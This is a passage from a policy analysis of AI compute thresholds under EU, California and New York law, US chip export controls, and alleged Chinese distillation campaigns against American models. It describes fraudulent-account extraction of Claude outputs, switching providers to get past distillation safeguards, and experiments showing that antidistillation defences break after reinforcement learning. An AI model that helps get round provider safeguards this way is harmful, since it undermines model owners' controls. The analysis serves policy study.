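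Counting the starting model's compute doesn't necessarily create duties for the person who fine-tunes it. The Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a third is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $1.7 million at $2 per H100-hour. The distillation run estimated earlier took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost 800 times less.

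If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 28 times the compute of the example run. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

The Act's definitions exclude many small actors in any case. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a person who fine-tunes a model at home and keeps it there hasn't placed it on the market.

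Different rules apply when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats whatever a provider does after its large pretraining run as further development of the same model, and says that distillation and quantization make it hard to tell where one model ends. A small student might therefore count as a version of its large teacher, in which case the company would have the same duties for both. It is unclear how the Commission would apply this to a student that began from a separate pretraining run.

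### California and New York

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. There is no federal equivalent, because the government revoked the 2023 executive order requiring companies to report training runs of this size.

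A frontier developer, meaning one that has trained a model above the threshold, must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

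New York originally planned to cover distilled models as well. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if two conditions held:

- The teacher was a frontier model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- The student's own final training run cost more than $5 million in compute.

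The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removes this clause by repealing the earlier article and replacing it with one that doesn't mention distillation. It also drops a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That complaint was about the bill in general, so it doesn't explain why the distillation clause was removed.

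Removing the clause made no difference to small actors. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the compute in the example run. The duties also applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for frontier training. The clause would mostly have affected a large company that trained a sizeable student model from scratch on the outputs of its own frontier model.

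Under the amended law, a small actor who downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier developer, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The fine-tuned model could appear to be a new frontier model, however, since the original training run counts toward the threshold.

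### Five models under the three laws

The table applies these rules to four released models and a hypothetical frontier model. The EU column assumes that the downloadable models meet the conditions for open-source release, and the figure for Qwen3.8-27B assumes 30 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Duties in the EU | Duties in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
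|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No provider duties for DeepSeek, because its modification was far too small | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Copyright policy and data summary | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Copyright policy and data summary, by August 2027 | None |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Copyright policy and data summary | None |
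| Hypothetical frontier model | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | All general-purpose duties, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Model report and incident reports, plus a risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |

None of the four released models reaches 10²⁵ FLOP on these estimates, including the two that need a server. GLM-5 is the most awkward case for the EU because its successor, GLM-5.3, has nearly the same number of parameters and can turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. The estimate for GLM-5 covers only pretraining. Later training would have to add about 50% more compute to bring a model like it above the threshold, and reinforcement learning on that scale is possible. If GLM-5.3 falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would need to designate it before Zhipu AI had any duty to evaluate its hacking abilities.

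Some models that run on a single card could cross the EU threshold just by being trained on more text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a dense 27-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 62 trillion tokens, less than twice the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. A mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters would need more than 550 trillion. The threshold could therefore soon cover a dense model but not an equally capable mixture-of-experts model that runs on the same card. Even the dense model would need over 600 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, so those states' laws are unlikely to cover models of this size.

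### Counting the teacher's compute

A lawmaker who wanted the thresholds to catch more distilled models could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the total would rise to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the EU's upper threshold. If Qwen3.8-27B had been distilled from GLM-5, its total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above that threshold. Any student of the hypothetical frontier model, however small, would cross all the thresholds.

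Counting the teacher's compute as part of the modification would change the EU's test for modifiers even more. DeepSeek-R1's 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would far exceed the threshold of a third of the compute used to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so everyone who fine-tuned that model on R1's traces and put the result on the market would become a provider. Most would owe only the copyright policy and data summary, so the change would add a lot of paperwork but very little safety testing.

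If the teacher's compute is counted in full, the same amount is also added however much the student learned from the teacher. The s1 model, which learned from only 1,000 Gemini traces, would have as much of Gemini's compute added to its total as a student that learned from a hundred million. A lawmaker could count only part of the teacher's compute, but there is no accepted way to choose the fraction.

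One way to avoid double standards is to count the compute that each developer itself used. To close loopholes, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on a model, including work the final model didn't need. By that principle, a company that trained a large teacher to make a small student would count the compute for both. A small developer who used somebody else's teacher would apparently count only the compute used to generate traces and train the student.

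Practical difficulties also arise when the teacher and student have different owners. The student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took, since many companies keep that figure secret, yet the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%. The developer may not know which model generated the training data either, because people publish traces, copy them and mix them with other text. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from the compute count because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The teacher's owner may be in another country, may have forbidden the distillation, and may never learn that it happened.

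New York's abandoned clause avoided some of these problems. It covered a student model if the teacher was a frontier model and training the student cost at least $5 million, so a regulator wouldn't have needed a combined total. But someone would still have had to prove which model was the teacher, and a $5 million minimum would miss runs that cost thousands. Lowering the minimum to $1,000 would bring in many ordinary developers along with the few dangerous ones. Puri's comparison of harmful campaigns with everyday computing work found a similar overlap.

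### Critics and defenders of thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to *Beyond Training*, Hooker considers thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable. More compute doesn't always mean more risk, and much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training.

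Epoch AI gives more detailed examples in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay it wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Reasoning training weakened that connection. OpenAI's o1 at high effort scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A threshold that counts all operations equally would hardly distinguish the two models.

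Epoch AI's next examples are distillation and synthetic data. Most policies count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it. Connecting a model to tools such as a web browser or a system for running code also makes it more capable without extra training. A regulator can fix some of these omissions by counting more kinds of compute, but Epoch AI points out that nobody understands well how much each kind contributes.

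Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points and propose a narrower use for thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators use them to choose which models deserve further scrutiny, then use evaluations and risk assessments to determine what the developer has to do. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures as the technology changes. On this view, a threshold can miss a small distilled model and still serve its purpose, which is to identify the few companies likely to develop new dangerous capabilities first.

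Epoch AI takes a similar position. Companies decide how much compute to allocate before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it between companies. Regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a measure that works in advance is valuable. Epoch AI also expects the most capable new models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets. But it worries that the compute regulators count may come to explain too little of a model's capability for thresholds to identify even these models.

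Defenders of the thresholds have the better argument about frontier developers, at least for now. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is easy to identify, and a false alarm does it little harm. Thresholds seem less effective at catching the large open-weight models that small actors distill. GLM-5 is below the EU threshold, yet its model family trails the best closed models in hacking by only 4 to 7 months. The EU could catch GLM-5 by lowering the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but efficiency gains would probably let a developer match it with less compute than that within a year. The Commission has the power to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks, and would probably have to do both to keep up.

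These laws therefore affect small actors mostly indirectly. A duty to evaluate a strong model before release may lead its developer to keep the parameters private or improve the safeguards. Once the parameters are public, the Commission can restrict access to the model on the EU market, but it can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

### A proposed ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

Aaron Scher and others at MIRI propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any fine-tuning or other post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Governments would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, so home users aren't the researchers' main concern.

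The ban on pretraining would affect small models considerably. A new 27-billion-parameter model could train on only about 6 trillion tokens, a fifth of the amount assumed for Qwen3.8-27B, before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP. None of the four released models in the table could legally be trained again from scratch. A 3-billion-parameter model could still be trained legally, since training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. VibeThinker-3B, which does very well at maths and programming, is that size.

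Distillation would fit easily under the limits:

| Training run | FLOP | Share of the 10²³ limit on post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 traces | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher | 10²² | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 150% |

The example distillation run is also well below the monitoring threshold. The treaty would stop another developer from repeating R1's reinforcement learning at full scale, but anyone could keep distilling student models from the existing R1.

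The treaty also sets a threshold for hardware. Owners would have to move clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor, but they could keep anything smaller, including a gaming card at home. Sixteen H100s are equivalent to about 60 gaming cards at the speeds assumed earlier, and they could finish the example distillation run in three days. An illegal fine-tuning run of 10²³ FLOP would take them about eight months, and a pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP nearly seven years. The hardware limit therefore fits the training limits quite well, as long as nobody secretly combines many small clusters.

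Existing models would remain in use, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of current AI and because a treaty could do little about parameters already on home computers. Small actors would keep the capabilities they had when the treaty took effect, and could improve them by distilling from any teacher model they could still download or rent.

Fixed limits would also become less strict over time. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, more than the estimated total for GLM-5. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and to let the treaty's governing body change the limits. Enforcing the research ban would be harder than counting chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that some efficiency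 gains appear only in large runs, which inspectors could stop. But a small team can discover a better way to filter reasoning traces on rented chips and publish it in an afternoon.

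## Controls in force: US chip limits and Chinese distillation

The American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips are the closest thing to a real-world test of compute controls. They have probably delayed some Chinese developers by months, but haven't stopped them from releasing strong open-weight models that small actors everywhere can download. The clearest reports of delay date from November 2026, when Chinese companies were losing access to both American chips abroad and American teacher models, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the chip controls.

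### How a delay in China could reach home users

The restrictions target large Chinese companies, but they also matter to small actors because those companies make many of the best open-weight models. Alibaba's smaller Qwen models run on a single gaming card, and developers elsewhere use them as starting points for their own student models. Larger Chinese models need a server, but developers can use them as teachers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the main teachers for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2.

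A capability usually appears first in a closed frontier model, then in a large open model, and then in one that fits on a single card:

arrival at home = arrival at the frontier + lag of large open models + further lag of single-card models

On general benchmarks, the first lag has recently been about four months, and the second has been between two months and a little over half a year. If a chip shortage added six months to the first lag, a home user would wait 12 to 17 months instead of 6 to 11, unless another developer released a comparable model sooner.

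Other developers might well fill the gap. Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines also release open-weight models, and as American companies they can buy all the chips they can afford. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, has the same score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, released in November. If Alibaba had been unable to release its model, home users would have waited three months for one as good. The wait could have been longer, though, because developers outside China also distill Chinese models.

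### The restrictions up to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, has tightened and loosened its rules several times:

- October 2022: The bureau restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: It revised those controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries.
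- January 2025: The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would drop the rule, and nobody ever enforced it.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the limits. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China, and it now began to judge each application separately.
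- May 2026: The bureau issued guidance that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
- November 2026: A new rule covered Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

Before the last of these, a Chinese company could use American chips without importing any, by renting time on them in another country. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news article, cites a report that NVIDIA chips abroad were crucial for developing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

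The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence from anyone who ships advanced American chips to an overseas data centre that they know will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. KIberblick puts the threshold for "significant" at about 750 H100s, or 330 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

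The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will reach banned buyers. US-based companies are exempt if they report their shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chip factories now have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

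A company can do a lot with 750 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, they would take roughly this long for jobs of the sizes estimated earlier:

| Job | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 traces | 1.5 hours |
| The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1 | 8 days |
| Pretraining GLM-5 | 1 year |
| Pretraining a model with four times GLM-5's active parameters on the same amount of text | 4 years |

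The rule therefore barely restricts distillation. It mainly restricts the pretraining of the next generation of large models, for which even one year is too long, let alone four. It doesn't cover small actors in Europe or the United States who rent the same chips.

### Alleged distillation campaigns

American companies accuse Chinese developers of making up for scarce chips by training on American models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies mainly through technical records of the requests, and other firms that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the links.

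Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures in September:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
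| Zhipu AI | None | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers as well as write them. Some of the increase may also come from better detection. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic's mid-2026 accusation against Alibaba covered only 28 million exchanges.

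Still, even the lower figures are large for making a small reasoning model. DeepSeek trained its six student models on about 800,000 examples, and s1 needed only 1,000. Looking for millions of coordinated requests may catch a large company, but it offers little protection against someone who wants a thousand good traces.

Two of the accusations concern models that small actors use. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and the 3.5 and 3.6 families include models that run on a gaming card. Alibaba released those small models in February and April, so it can't have trained them on the 151 million exchanges, which began in May. If the accusation is right, Alibaba must have collected other exchanges earlier.

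The other accusation is that Zhipu, before releasing GLM-5.3, used another American company's top model to solve hacking puzzles and trained on the results. GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that Ament and colleagues later used to break into Firefox. Safeguards on the American models didn't prevent this, although Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable, its strongest generally available model, led Zhipu to give up on it and switch to other models.

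Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation can give a student model dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either subject. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so this finding in particular needs an independent test.

### Washington's accusations and China's reply

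In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that the administration promised to share intelligence with AI companies and help them develop defences. Kratsios conceded that the copies lack some of the originals' abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

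Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, found the memo's plan weak. Uren compared it to Washington's information sharing and diplomatic protests, which had failed to stop twenty years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. Uren thought the memo should have proposed tighter chip controls, and suspected that the administration left them out because President Trump was about to visit Beijing.

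On 8 September, three US security agencies went further, as MeriTalk reported. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, to alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect distillation, and to share their findings with each other.

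The agencies' account of DeepSeek doesn't support that strong a claim. It lists a dozen models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but only those in the GPT-4 family existed before R1 came out in January 2025. Training on a weaker model's outputs can still help with writing or legal questions, which are among the skills the agencies list, but R1 was far better than GPT-4o at competition maths, so it can't have got that ability by copying GPT-4o. The later models on the list, such as GPT-5, may have contributed to DeepSeek's updates of R1 and V3.

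China's embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", Uren reports. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique in AI development, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

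The officials are right that distillation is standard. It is legal, American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and both Anthropic and the three agencies call it legitimate in itself. The American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* acknowledges the charge that this complaint is hypocritical, since American companies trained their own models on text scraped from the internet.

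Some Chinese researchers openly describe training on American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne gives several examples. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to spread AI through manufacturing, but they don't tell companies to copy American models.

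### Whether followers can keep up with less compute

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI also estimates that the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which is consistent with this gap, though a single site is weak evidence about a whole country.

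Epoch AI asks whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can keep up by using it better. One way would be to invent better algorithms. A shortage of chips does encourage efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so rivals with more compute can test more ideas. The leaders also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

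Copying the leaders' algorithms is easier. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. However, the leaders can copy their followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. A follower who learns of an improvement also needs a new training run to use it, while the leaders keep advancing.

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how followers keep up, because it helps them more than it helps leaders. The amount of compute it saves depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's distilled models matched ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining compute, and on competition maths they matched models that had used orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed by several-fold but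 less than tenfold, which would narrow the gap between followers and leaders without closing it.

A rough calculation turns this into time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level after

ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years

If distillation makes the follower's compute go four times as far, the remaining gap is a factor of 2.5, and the wait is

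ln(2.5) / ln(6) ≈ 0.5 years

Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months, much closer to the second result. That is some evidence that distillation matters, but anything else that makes the gap in usable compute smaller than tenfold would also shorten the lag.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's estimate is compatible with both views, since distillation could be the largest single factor while the others still account for much of the progress. Just Security, which favours sanctions, admits that outsiders can't easily measure how much a particular campaign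 improved a model.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because copying a model on a large scale also takes advanced chips. But the distillation training itself takes few chips. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on all of them would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about 30 hours on 750 H100s. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the steps before and after distillation. Pretraining needs a large cluster, and Epoch AI notes that developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well on many kinds of task.

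Epoch AI expects China's position to change little over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic chip production limit their Chinese rivals. Tang Jie, chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening. Epoch AI is much less certain about the longer run, because China may catch up in making chips.

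### Reported delays at Chinese developers

DeepSeek's V4 is an early sign that the controls cause delays. The company first tried to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to NVIDIA's, which delayed the release considerably, according to Uren. A Chinese blogger attributed the lack of image features in V4 to shortages of computing power and money. DeepSeek estimated in its report that the model was three to six months behind the frontier.

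The strongest evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but fell behind schedule and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. One source said the new rule on overseas data centres could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive in about mid-2027, according to KIberblick.

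The new chip rule probably didn't cause Zhipu's original delay, because GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect. A source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. But the rule could lengthen the delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5. If the number of active parameters has grown in proportion, training it on the same amount of text would take the four years shown in the table above.

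All of this comes from anonymous sources, and most of it is a forecast. When Reuters published, the rule was a week old and data centres had almost three months left to apply for licences. Zhipu and Moonshot may also prefer to blame Washington for delays that have other causes. Large training runs often go wrong, and a model of 3 trillion parameters would be a big step for any company.

For someone who relies only on Moonshot's models, a longer interval between releases increases the average lag by only half the added time. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the average age is six months. Just before each release, the lag is longer by the full six months.

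Zhipu is also finding ways to do more with the chips it has. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, the chip shortage has encouraged Zhipu to fit more ability into a smaller model, which is what home users need. GLM-5.4 is still far too big for a gaming graphics card, but other developers could apply the same design to models that fit on one.

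Several other things make the effect of the controls hard to measure:

- Chinese companies have obtained banned chips. A senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, NVIDIA's fastest at the time, as Just Security reports.
- Until November, they could rent chips abroad, and some carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia.
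- Huawei's chips are good enough to run DeepSeek's V4, even though the attempt to train on them failed. Using them for customers frees NVIDIA's for training.
- The United States loosened its own limits on the H200 in January 2026, so the controls weren't equally strict throughout.

Chinese developers have used smuggled and rented chips to get around US controls. Strict controls might have delayed Chinese models much longer, so the short lag of the past few years doesn't prove that chip limits can't work. It's also unclear whether the existing controls have worked, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. If the US hadn't imposed them, China might also have invested less in Huawei's chips.

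The November rule may even help some small actors slightly, because chips that Chinese companies can't rent are available to everyone else. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an NVIDIA B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. The fall may have other causes.

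### Defences against distillation

The owner of a closed model can make it harder to distil. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, blocks requests that seem intended for distillation, asks users it suspects to prove their identity, and shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace.

These measures seem to have some effect, since Reuters' source partly attributed Zhipu's delay to them. But a distiller who finds one company's defences too strong can switch to another company's models, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable. Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The protection is therefore only about as good as the defences of the least careful company with a strong model.

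Experiments also suggest that some defences against distillation are weaker than the usual tests indicate. Researchers usually distil a student and check its scores immediately, but a serious developer would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, tested defences after this further training.

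One defence, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's answers so that they make worse training data. The researchers applied it at three strengths to a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and trained students with 0.5 billion parameters on the altered answers. The defence also cut the teacher's own performance on the training questions by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, the students did worse than one trained on unaltered answers. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with it. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers had still helped.

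Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student model, and it did so by cutting the teacher model's performance by 86%. No company could sell such a model, and the researchers doubt that customers would accept even a 10% loss.

Showing only summaries of the reasoning did no better. After reinforcement learning, student models that had learned from the information in the summaries and answers improved about as much as those that had learned from full traces. A company could show less, but that would also hurt honest customers, such as a mathematician who needs the same complete proof that a distiller does. The researchers think defences that consider whole batches of requests might work better than those that alter single answers.

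These results are likely because distillation widens the range of problems a student model can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent. A student model trained on damaged data may get low scores at first but still succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

The experiments covered maths, where answers are easy to check, and the student models trained both ways had at most 3 billion parameters. A defence might last longer for skills harder to check, such as planning laboratory work.

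A defence that only forces distillers to add reinforcement learning still raises their costs. At $2 per H100-hour, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model would cost around $19,000, compared with $2,300 for the example distillation run. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a company or a well-funded criminal group.

### Proposed laws against distillation

Congress is considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in November to keep new American technology from foreign companies and give the United States more time to make its models safe. Hansen also wants the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods.

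A separate, milder bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One of its sponsors argued that staying ahead is very expensive for American companies and that distillation rewards theft over innovation.

Just Security argues that the government needn't wait for Congress. It recommends first adding the developers to the Entity List, then banning American cloud companies from supplying them with training compute, and finally cutting them off from the American financial system. It says better defences alone won't work because a company that gets caught loses only some accounts. But it admits that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that China could retaliate by restricting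 exports of critical minerals. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and has since released GLM-5, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4.

All these proposals concern foreign companies that take answers from closed American models. They could slow the release of strong open-weight models, which would delay small actors' access to them. But they would do little to stop someone from distilling a model whose weights are already public.

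### Why open-weight teachers limit these defences

Every defence described above depends on the owner running the teacher model. The owner of a closed model can see requests, ban accounts and hide the model's reasoning. Once a developer has downloaded an open-weight teacher, nobody else sees the requests, and the developer can see its full reasoning traces.

Small actors can already choose from many such teachers, including DeepSeek-R1, which replaced the closed Gemini as the teacher for s1.1. Even large companies use them. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-OSS-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, which is odd in a warning about the theft of proprietary abilities, because OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download.

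Cutting off access to proprietary models such as Claude and GPT would still set back a small actor that distills from them, because the open-weight alternatives are some months behind the frontier. The effect could be greater if, as Washington claims, the open-weight models themselves depend on distilling closed ones, because their next versions would then improve more slowly too. The effect would be smaller if engineering and reinforcement learning explain more of the open-weight models' progress.

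Companies' decisions about what to release may matter as much as any of these controls, and Epoch AI points out that companies often change their minds. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, but by April 2026 the company was planning to keep its next generation closed at first and release open versions "eventually". Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. After DeepSeek released R1, however, Baidu openly released a model it had been expected to keep closed. If Alibaba and Zhipu kept their next models closed, home users would have to rely on American and other open-weight developers for anything newer than what they had already downloaded.
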